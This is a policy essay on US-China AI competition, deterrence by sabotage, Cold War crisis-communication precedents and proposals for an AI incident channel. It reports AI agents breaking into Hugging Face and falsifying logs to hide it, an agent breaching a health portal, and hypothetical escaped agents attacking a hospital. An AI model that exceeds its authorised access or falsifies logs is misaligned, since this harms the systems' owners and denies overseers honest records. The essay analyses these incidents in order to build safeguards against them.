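Opponents of a bargain argue that a commanding American lead would be safer. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, because a leader that is far enough ahead can take full safety precautions without losing the race. Katzke and Futerman report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In September 2026 he advocated slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety research could catch up.

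A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. Trump has cited preserving the American lead as a reason to avoid new guardrails, which gives up the benefit the model predicts. The lead would also have to be large, because a modest one could leave China in the position that Stafford and colleagues consider most dangerous, hostile and close enough to gamble.

Katzke and Futerman add that if China's leaders believed an American project would end their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, they might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Success would also be dangerous for the country that achieved it, because the few people who controlled such a system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else there.

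Another objection to talks is that they help whichever side is behind. Beijing has used meetings on AI to complain about export controls, so it hopes to gain more than safety from the talks. But the laggard may agree to restraint only if the leader shares technology with it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides falls in a middle range. The objection applies much less to an incident channel, which need not transfer any technology.

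Safety knowledge can also make weapons better. An American technique that stopped language models from inventing facts or flattering commanders would make Chinese command software safer, but also more useful in a war. Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can even increase the total risk, because countries become willing to use more dangerous versions of it. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk, and that level is lower between hostile rivals. This is a good reason to share selectively. For example, an account of how a warning system failed would add less to a rival's military power than the code that fixed it.

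Neither an American lead nor an agreement with China would control other AI developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could match the American and Chinese leaders, but they would matter more if training became cheaper.

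### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects both a voluntary halt and a race for monopoly. It argues that militaries want the capabilities a halt would ban, and that China would not accept a US attempt to dominate it. It predicts that each power will deter the other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could bring dominance or escape control. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the situation.

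A government would begin with espionage and then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers' cooling or power and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten other targets.

In the restraint game, the threat of sabotage lowers the reward for racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side might get 4 for mutual restraint, 5 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 for restraint while the other races. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and leaves a lone racer with 2 instead of 5, racing alone is worth 5 − 3*q* on average. When *q* is above 1/3, that is less than the payoff for mutual restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. At *q* = 2/3 it matches the original trust dilemma, in which restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 2/3 likely to show restraint too. Sabotage can therefore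 make trust useful, but mutual restraint still depends on that trust.

Katzke and Futerman had argued a few months earlier that the risk of such attacks was a reason not to race, because a limited strike could grow into a war between nuclear powers. The two papers predict similar behaviour but disagree about whether leaders would keep it under control. Hendrycks and colleagues weaken their own case for optimism when they warn that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Officials willing to accept that risk might also risk being sabotaged.

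It is also hard to tell which projects would justify an attack. A data centre may be training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues list the ability to find every mobile nuclear launcher among the advances that could upset the nuclear balance. By their reasoning, Beijing could treat an American program to track its launchers as a target for sabotage, and Washington might see the sabotage as the start of a war.

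Advocates of deterrence by sabotage propose inspections, data centres far from cities, clarity about which attacks are more serious than others, and formal understandings not to fortify data centres. Most of these measures require the two governments to talk, so the strategy would need some of the cooperation it is supposed to make unnecessary.

Sabotage could also undermine the channel for reporting AI incidents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often fail unpredictably, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. Before reporting a malfunction to China, an American laboratory would have to consider whether China had caused it.

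## What past agreements between rivals show

History shows how a few rivals behaved once they had an agreement, which formal models have to assume. The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements to keep accidents from starting a war, and they kept using them even when relations were very bad. The United States and China borrowed some of the same ideas, but Beijing has often cut contact during crises, when it is most needed.

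### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. The negotiators chose teletype over a telephone because they feared that hasty or mistranslated speech could make a crisis worse. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, messages over the link took minutes, and operators tested it every day.

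*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) examines the hotline's first use in a major crisis. In June 1967, while Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. The hotline worked best on 8 June, after Israel attacked an American surveillance ship, the USS Liberty. According to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*, Johnson assured Kosygin that the American forces racing to the ship were not targeting Soviet ones. Kosygin told Johnson that he had passed the news to Egypt.

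On other days the hotline helped less. Neither leader used it in the three weeks before the war, while the crisis was building. On 6 June, Soviet officials took about ten hours to send a message that their leaders had apparently already approved. When Johnson complained that Soviet media were accusing American forces of joining the war, Soviet officials checked with their ships' crews, learned that the accusation was false and dropped it, but never told Johnson. On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to threaten Soviet action, "including military". Simon and Simon mainly credit level-headed decisions in Washington for the peaceful outcome. They also found that the hotline could be faster than other sources of information. A KGB officer arranged to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had finished their exchange by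 then.

There is little evidence from later crises. Simon and Simon count 11 known uses of the hotline during the Cold War, but scholars have ready access only to the messages from 1967. *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War?* finds no evidence that the hotline ever averted a nuclear disaster. The hotline was still well worth its cost if it prevented even one misreading of a fleet's movements.

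The hotline's designers deliberately left its use open. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a 1962 American paper which stated that it was unnecessary to list in advance every situation that might call for a message. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added a duty to report. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, each had to notify the other immediately if an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation created a risk of nuclear war, or if warning systems detected unidentified objects. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 is closer to the original 1963 hotline, since officials may use it but have no published duty to do so.

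### Rules for ships and a meeting every year

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and their aircraft passed dangerously close. The two navies signed an agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972. Ships had to avoid collisions and stay out of each other's formations, and surveillance ships had to keep a safe distance. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy, so neither side had to give up weapons.

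The navies also met every year to review incidents. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how the Americans nearly skipped the 1980 meeting. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier, and in April the US Navy complained of repeated Soviet violations around the USS Harlan County, a ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises. The navy's chief considered postponing the meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations and that Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more extravagant parties.

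In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the US raised patterns of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The US had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman's praise is more credible because he was building up the US Navy to fight the Soviet one and had little reason to flatter it.

Keeping the meetings private helped. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler reports that the US Navy had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for the documents it brought to them. At one meeting, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The admiral could hardly have said this if he had expected it to become public.

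The rules didn't end the incidents. Winkler's book on the subject lists more than 300 since 1972 involving American forces and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navy, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. It is hard to judge from that total whether the rules worked, because it does not show how often the ships met or how many incidents there would have been without rules. In the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, the Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation. But that change may be enough to avoid accidental war, because navies that shadow each other at a safe distance are less likely to sink each other's ships by mistake.

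### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s American officials and experts shared the idea with the Soviet Union, because a rogue Soviet officer with a working warhead would have endangered Americans too.

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares the Soviet case with later ones. The United States shared more complex nuclear safety and security technology with Russia after the Cold War but withheld it from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around 2000.

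Ding attributes the difference to the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides' experts. An American can suggest a coded lock without revealing anything about American warheads. But engineers may build an advanced lock deep into a weapon so that a thief can't bypass it, and they can't help a rival do the same without discussing how weapons work, which risks giving away secrets on both sides. Experts who have worked together for years are better at judging what they can safely explain.

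American and Chinese nuclear scientists had less of this shared experience. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn, so the Americans would have had more to teach and more to lose in an exchange. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which made sharing politically almost impossible.

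Four cases are too few to prove the explanation. Russia in the 1990s was also poorer and friendlier to Washington, and it had thousands of warheads that might go missing. Any of these facts could explain why the United States helped. Still, it is useful that Ding studied refusals as well as successes.

For AI, the equivalent of the simple idea might be advice to record what a decision support system recommended and who approved it. Sharing the code that makes such a system reliable would be closer to helping with an advanced lock. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests that Washington may be safer discussing risk management and incident reports than technical matters. It also concludes from the history of the locks that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

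That contact is now mostly unofficial, at least on nuclear security. Ten years ago the US and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that their rivalry has since derailed official work, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

### Why the Chinese versions worked less well

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for annual talks on safety at sea. Winkler, who advised the US delegation, writes that the Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because they did not want a Cold War label for the relationship with China. The new agreement took over many provisions of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement but not its system of signals between ships.

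On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. An earlier agreement between the two militaries had given them a place to discuss close encounters, but no detailed rules on how their pilots should fly during one. They did not adopt such rules until 2014 for ships and 2015 for aircraft.

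The United States and China also set up telephone hotlines, one between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In August 2022, Beijing cut military contacts over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. By contrast, the NZ Herald noted that American and Russian commanders were still using a line to keep their forces in Syria apart, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a special crisis line. Wei declined the call, according to the Pentagon's account in the Associated Press' *'It just rang'* (2023). China's defence ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created the proper atmosphere for a call. The line worked, but Beijing treated answering it as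 conditional on American conduct.

China has taken calls when it saw a reason to. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told the Senate in 2021 that he had called his Chinese counterpart twice in the previous year because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Washington has also dropped channels. The first Trump administration abandoned a high-level security dialogue in 2019, two years after setting it up (Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

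Contact improved in 2026. Yang Zhibin, the Chinese commander responsible for the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo of the US Pacific Command for the first time, at a conference in Canada. In *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting*, a commentary in the state-run *Global Times*, Hai (2026) wrote that "communication is not compromise." On 2 and 3 November, US and Chinese officials held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington. They discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). But these meetings took place in a good year for relations, so they do not show whether Beijing would answer if another aircraft crashed.

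### Do safety rules encourage patrols?

American ships and aircraft regularly patrol near China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. In the Chinese view, the risk of a dangerous encounter can help deter these patrols, so rules that make encounters safer encourage more of them. Agreeing to the rules might also look like accepting that the patrols are legitimate.

The United States says its forces have a right to be there. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has special rights over fish, oil and other resources within 200 nautical miles of its coast. China claims that these rights extend beyond economic matters. The United States, which has never joined the convention, treats most of the area as international waters where any navy may operate. Paparo has said he believes Chinese leaders ordered their forces to be more aggressive in the hope that American and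 partner forces would leave. If he is right, risky interceptions are deliberate policy, and better training for Chinese pilots won't stop them.

The Chinese argument is coherent, but the policy has not worked very well. China lost a pilot in the 2001 collision, and the United States resumed surveillance flights within weeks. The argument helps explain why the 1972 agreement lasted better. The Soviet and American navies followed each other around the world, so both had crews to protect. Chinese forces patrol near the United States much less often than American forces patrol near China, so Beijing benefits less from a rule that protects patrols.

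Another explanation, from Winkler, is that the 1972 agreement was between governments, whereas the Chinese ones are between defence ministries. He proposes raising the Chinese agreements to government level. That might help, but Beijing will also stop diplomatic talks outside the defence ministry, as it did when it suspended arms control talks in 2024.

Beijing could raise the same objection to AI safety agreements. If American forces used AI to track Chinese mobile missile launchers, a channel for explaining the software's mistakes could make it less dangerous for Washington to keep tracking them, so a Chinese planner might prefer to leave the Americans worried about how China would react. The objection is much weaker for accidents that neither side wants to risk, such as a false missile warning.

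### An incident with no flag on it

In 1980 American sailors could see which Soviet ships and aircraft had come too close to the Harlan County. An AI incident could be harder to trace. If an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, escaped from a test at an American company and shut down the computers of a Chinese port, engineers there would see only that their computers had failed. The cause could be a criminal, the Pentagon, a bug in their own software or the company's agent.

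The US government may not know about the escape either, because the company would probably learn of it first and its lawyers might want to investigate before telling anyone. If somebody had copied the model, even the company might not know who was running it. The navies could correct their captains because they commanded them, but an American treasury secretary does not command a company's engineers. A government that wants to report AI incidents to a rival therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report those incidents to the government quickly.

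The 1971 duty to report unexplained incidents fits this case better than the naval rules do. Without having to identify the culprit, Washington could tell Beijing that it knew of the failure, had not ordered it and was investigating. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Regular reviews would help a little, because a government that often gave false explanations would eventually have to answer for them.

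Perry World House points out that private companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, so an agreement can refer to them without exposing a secret military programme. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), commercial laboratories often publish safety research because they can separate it from research into performance. In military software, the two often overlap.

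Mistakes in sharing AI technology are harder to contain because files are easy to copy. Somebody has to build each nuclear lock and install it in a weapon, whereas one leaked file can improve thousands of AI systems within a day. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses this kind of risk and lists verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable areas for cooperation.

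China also has fewer advanced chips and far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, so it may lose more from openness. Comparing test results could show how far its models lag, and explaining a failure in its nuclear warning software could reveal weaknesses in its small arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union were much closer to equals in 1972, so the US-China maritime agreement is the better comparison for AI, though it is less encouraging.

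Several practices from the Cold War could still work. Officials could test an AI channel every day, as the hotline's operators did, so that its staff would have practice before a crisis. They could meet privately on a fixed date to review incidents, with engineers and officers who could change the systems involved. They could also start by sharing simple advice that reveals little about either side's technology. These practices require little trust between the two countries, but they cannot ensure that a leader will answer a call.

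### Successes are easier to remember

People who propose AI agreements tend to cite past agreements that worked. Suppose rivals have set up 40 crisis channels and only 10 of them helped in a crisis. If published accounts cover 9 of the 10 successes but only 6 of the 30 failures, a reader who finds those 15 cases will conclude that such channels work 60% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

Even a complete list of agreements could mislead, because rivals tend to sign them when relations are improving, as Washington and Moscow did in 1972. A calmer period afterwards may result more from the improvement than from the agreement. The annual naval meetings of the early 1980s are stronger evidence because they continued after relations had collapsed. Political tension could still delay them, as in 1985, when the United States postponed one for six months after a Soviet soldier killed an American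 officer in East Germany.

There is also a bias in the other direction, which may make the public record of US-China military contacts look somewhat worse than the contacts were. When a rule prevents a collision, there is no incident to record, and a successful call may stay secret. Austin's unanswered call made the news, while Milley's call, which calmed a frightened general, stayed secret for months.

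## Expert proposals for an AI incident channel and for checking promises

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they did not set its rules. Experts from both countries have proposed rules, mostly about who should report what, to whom and how quickly. They have made less progress on how either government could check the other's promises. Checking promises about very large training runs looks feasible, since these need many chips and a lot of electricity, but checking promises to keep weapons under human control looks close to impossible.

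Accidents with AI agents in 2026 made the need for an incident channel clearer. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, so neither had much reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion. A Chinese ministry would have more reason to suspect this if an American agent breached its systems.

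### What the unofficial dialogue proposed

The most detailed proposals come from the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Tsinghua side. The participants think governments listen to them. Brookings (2025) noted with pride that Biden and Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions, a principle the two teams had already agreed on. If the dialogue did help bring about that endorsement, it probably had more influence in Beijing, because the United States had already adopted the rule for its own forces in its 2022 nuclear review.

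About two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented new proposals by two participants, one American, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and one Chinese, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he called for a military hotline for AI incidents. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could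 not use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

These rules, like earlier American assurances about human control, would still let a president order an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear command. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, went further in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier text from the same dialogue. Replying to Sisson, he suggested that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command at all. That would address Chinese fears of a deliberate attack, but it would take an option away from American planners, and neither government could tell from outside whether the other's cyber units were keeping the pledge.

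Kahl also proposed requiring a person to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a surveillance aircraft or one ship shadows another. This rule is clearer than Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, because nobody has to decide whether a military action is "major". It would be harder to apply to warships with automatic guns, though a captain whose ship is only being followed can usually keep the guns under manual control safely.

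Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. In the Tsinghua collection, he recommends dividing nuclear operations into steps and looking for risks in each. This would cover dangers that the Lima sentence leaves out, such as software that sends an order to the wrong unit. The American think tank CNAS (2026) wanted Trump to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with such details. Sun would also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle.

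Sisson and Jiang do not speak for their governments, and neither government has publicly endorsed what they proposed in September. Beijing insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers.

### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

A channel works badly if the people at each end disagree about which incidents belong in it. Sisson's earlier text divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis may begin with a technical failure, such as a model error or a distorted signal, or when a government's system disrupts or destroys something, on purpose or by accident. The victim sees only the action and its effect, and has to guess the cause.

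Sisson would normally rank the dangers by multiplying the probability of each by its seriousness, but nobody has a sound way to estimate the probabilities. She proposes either counting the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could start a crisis or beginning with the systems closest to use. Sun prefers to start with mature systems while watching for new ones that might arrive suddenly. That seems sensible for an incident channel, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the software that militaries use to sort intelligence already exist.

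Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, has called for shared terms for AI risks and shared levels of response. His affiliation makes the call notable because security ministries tend to be wary of telling rivals about failures, but the call does not commit the ministry. The minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. On the American side, Kahl similarly suggested a joint list of failures and incidents, sorted by risk, number of scenarios and closeness to use.

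The table shows an invented scale of this kind. The deadlines run from the moment when a government learns of the incident.

| Level | Example | Who speaks to whom | First message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent copies a public website against its owner's wishes | Technical staff, in a regular summary | Within a month |
| 2 | An agent enters a private company's network and does no lasting damage | Technical staff | Within a day |
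| 3 | An agent disables a hospital or part of a power grid | Technical staff, then senior officials | Within half an hour |
| 4 | An agent reaches a nuclear command system | The two leaders' offices | At once |

The top level is based on the view of Sisson, who told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, which would leave out levels 1 and 2. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources, which would include level 2 and much of level 1.

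Chan's threshold would produce fewer reports. Under Triolo's, staff might handle hundreds of minor cases a year and could miss a serious one, but they would also get practice, and each government would learn what the other's ordinary accidents look like. A monthly summary of the minor cases would keep most of this benefit without an alert for each one.

Some incidents would be hard to place on any such scale. *World Weekly*, a programme on Chinese state television, recounted a CNN report from September that an AI system for analysing intelligence had wrongly identified a merchant ship on the high seas as carrying nuclear material. An American patrol was preparing to board when an officer reviewed the intelligence report and found that AI had helped to produce it. No machine acted by itself, and nobody was hurt. But if the ship had been Chinese and the Americans had boarded it, Beijing would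 have wanted to know about the AI's role. Kahl's list could cover such a case if it included bad AI advice that people follow as well as machines that act alone.

### One accident, step by step

Chan gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Hospitals are plausible victims because, as Just Security points out, healthcare providers already struggle to keep up with good cyber defence practice.

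In a hypothetical incident, an American company is testing an agent that searches for weaknesses in a practice network, and someone has left an internet connection open. At 9 a.m. on a Monday in China (5 p.m. on Sunday in California), the agent uses a leaked password to enter a Chinese hospital's network. By 10 a.m. it has overloaded the patient records server, so doctors switch to paper and ambulances go to other hospitals. By noon Chinese investigators have traced the traffic to an American data centre.

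The company's engineers notice at 2 p.m. Chinese time, stop the agent, and then have to tell the US government. Triolo says both countries would first need to require such reports from major AI companies.

Officials then compare the report with the agreed threshold, probably before they are sure of the facts. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the agent caused the hospital's failure, and that staying silent if it did would be ten times as harmful as raising a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the agent was responsible, they should notify Beijing when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, so at 20% they should send the message. The ratio of ten is invented, but whenever silence would be much more harmful than a false alarm, officials should not wait until they are certain.

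Technical staff send the first message. They could briefly report that an American company's agent may have entered the listed addresses at the stated time, that the company has stopped it, that the US government did not order the entry, and that more information will follow. The table compares two versions of the afternoon, in Chinese time.

| Step | No agreed rules | Agreed rules |
|---|---|---|
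| The company stops the agent | 2 p.m. | 2 p.m. |
| The company tells its government | 6 p.m. | 2.30 p.m. |
| Officials decide to notify Beijing | 8 p.m. | 2.45 p.m. |
| Beijing receives the first message | 9 p.m. | 3 p.m. |

Chinese investigators who traced the traffic at noon would wait nine hours for an explanation in the first version and three in the second. Most of the six hours saved come from the company reporting earlier, and a faster telephone line would save almost nothing. The rules also cannot shorten the five hours before the engineers noticed, so better monitoring inside companies would help as much as any diplomatic agreement.

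The Chinese side then has to check the answer. The Americans could send the addresses the agent used, the accounts it logged into, the time of each action and when the company cut it off. If the hospital's own records match, the agent was almost certainly responsible. The company's records have to come from a machine the agent could not reach, because the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify logs.

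A match would not prove that the incident was an accident, because an intelligence agency could run an attack from a company's test system and send the same records. Better evidence would be a test plan written before the event, or signs that the agent had also entered unrelated networks in other countries. Chinese investigators might still suspect a cover story, but they would have a reason to wait, which is the message's purpose at 3 p.m.

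Both governments would worry about what they gave away in the exchange. An account of how the agent got in would describe a weakness that China could look for in other hospitals, including American ones. China would reveal something about its defences by confirming what the agent had touched. If the PLA ran the hospital, Beijing might refuse to confirm anything. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two governments protect such information.

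The recipient also has to be able to tell that a message is genuine. Kahl recommends that the two countries agree on ways to verify text and voices on official channels, and commit not to use AI to imitate each other's communications. The PLA's request for a deepfake system shows why Americans might want these safeguards, and Chinese officials no doubt have their own suspicions.

### If the agent is Chinese

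If the countries were reversed, the slowest step would probably be waiting for China's top leadership to settle on a response. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argued in January 2026 that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States before then, which "may take days if not longer". Reuters quoted her about military hotlines, but an official responsible for AI would have the same reason to keep quiet.

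The most useful remedy would be for Xi's government to approve in advance a standard first message for each level of incident, so that an engineer on duty could fill in the addresses and times and send it without asking anyone. The message would contain no apology or judgement about blame, since those need political approval. It is uncertain whether Beijing would delegate even this much, because the Party closely supervises contact with foreigners.

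Many Chinese models are also free to download. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded DeepSeek model to run an agent that broke into an American hospital's computers, DeepSeek would have no logs and Beijing would have nothing to report. Washington could still use the channel to ask about the attack, but it might not believe Beijing's truthful answer that it did not know.

Automated defences would leave people less time. Jiang warned that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity on its own, and that the other side might see the response as an attack and retaliate before understanding what had happened. Just Security notes that decades of cyber operations between rivals have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because people controlled and carefully calibrated them. Two programs responding to each other in seconds would remove that restraint. A message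 that takes an hour would arrive long after the exchange and could only help the two governments decide whether to stop there. Jiang's hotline therefore needs something like Sisson's rule, which would make the programs wait for a person before striking back at anything important.

### Who would send the message

The foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control is the obvious Chinese body to negotiate about military AI. Its formal responsibilities include AI, nuclear weapons and missiles. Its diplomats can connect an AI accident with the nuclear risks it might create, but they cannot give orders to the PLA or inspect a company's servers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has authority over companies but not over military systems.

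Beijing could also hold technical exchanges through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions founded in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association, a network of existing laboratories and research centres, can find an engineer who understands a failure but cannot require anyone to report failures.

In Washington, responsibility is spread among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. The closest American counterpart on technical matters is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Trump administration formed from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. The center tests advanced models, and its staff know the companies' engineers. But the administration set it up to work through voluntary agreements, so a company would not have to report an accident to it.

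Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Existing institutions would be quicker to use, but they are mostly civilian, and a report about a failed PLA drone or an American targeting program would have to come from the militaries. A practical arrangement might give each country one duty office that receives every message and has the authority to wake someone in each of the other agencies. Without such an office, an American who called the Department of Arms Control about an AI incident at a hospital could spend the first hour finding out who regulates the company involved.

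Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told *World Weekly* in early October that he understood the channel was already running. In November, Sputnik cited Bessent, who was in a much better position to know, as saying that the two countries were still establishing it.

### Common ground in documents and in research

The November dialogue was supposed to cover more than accidents, and researchers have tried to work out which subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages. They labelled each relevant passage by the risk or type of governance it addressed, then graded the overlap between the two countries' positions as strong if they consistently agreed, moderate if they partly agreed, and weak if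 they differed fundamentally. Two researchers graded each case separately and settled their differences by discussion.

The researchers found at least moderate overlap on every major risk they tracked except privacy. Subjects with strong or moderate overlap included opaque algorithms, unreliable systems, involving many groups in governance, and using AI to improve safety. The researchers left out international declarations, so most of the documents they studied were written for domestic readers. This makes the overlap more convincing, since the writers had less reason to please a foreign government.

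However, Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Chinese documents outnumbered American ones by about two to one. The grades also depend on judgement, and the researchers did not calculate how often two readers working independently agreed.

Both countries say that the users of an AI system should know something about how it works. The American standard used in the comparison treats this as a basis for accountability, and a Chinese standard requires disclosure of certain information about the model. But similar wording can hide a difference that matters for diplomacy, because a government can sincerely want companies to be open with their customers and still refuse to tell a rival anything. The study is best read as a list of subjects that the two countries could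 discuss at a first meeting without arguing.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, considers what might go wrong if the two countries did research together. They examined four areas of safety research and looked for these dangers:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country that shares.
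- It could expose secrets.
- It could give somebody an opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software.

Training a model on people's ratings is an example of the first danger, because the technique makes models both safer and more useful. Secrets are the main problem with testing whether a model can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A good test needs questions that only a weapons expert could answer, and the correct answers are themselves dangerous. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange ways of testing advanced models, and the weapons tests are among the most important and the hardest to share.

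Bucknall and colleagues concluded that research on verification and shared protocols may be particularly well suited to cooperation. One such protocol might be an agreed procedure for shutting down an escaped AI agent, which would do little to improve anyone's weapons. They assessed risks and feasibility but not benefits, so an area could rate well for being harmless even if it isn't useful. They also describe the Lima agreement as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, which goes well beyond what Biden and Xi said.

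Scientists could build on existing collaboration. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers since 2017. Most of this work takes place in universities, without help from either government. Verification research would eventually need both governments to take part, because they own what would be verified.

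### Checking a limit on training runs

An incident channel can start without inspections. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants the talks to go further and produce safety agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and modestly limit American capabilities. Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and stolen models. Brookings objects that both ideas are more than one can reasonably hope for in the next phase. McGuire himself told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. But inspection methods take years to develop, so governments that might want limits later would have to start developing them well before any agreement was likely.

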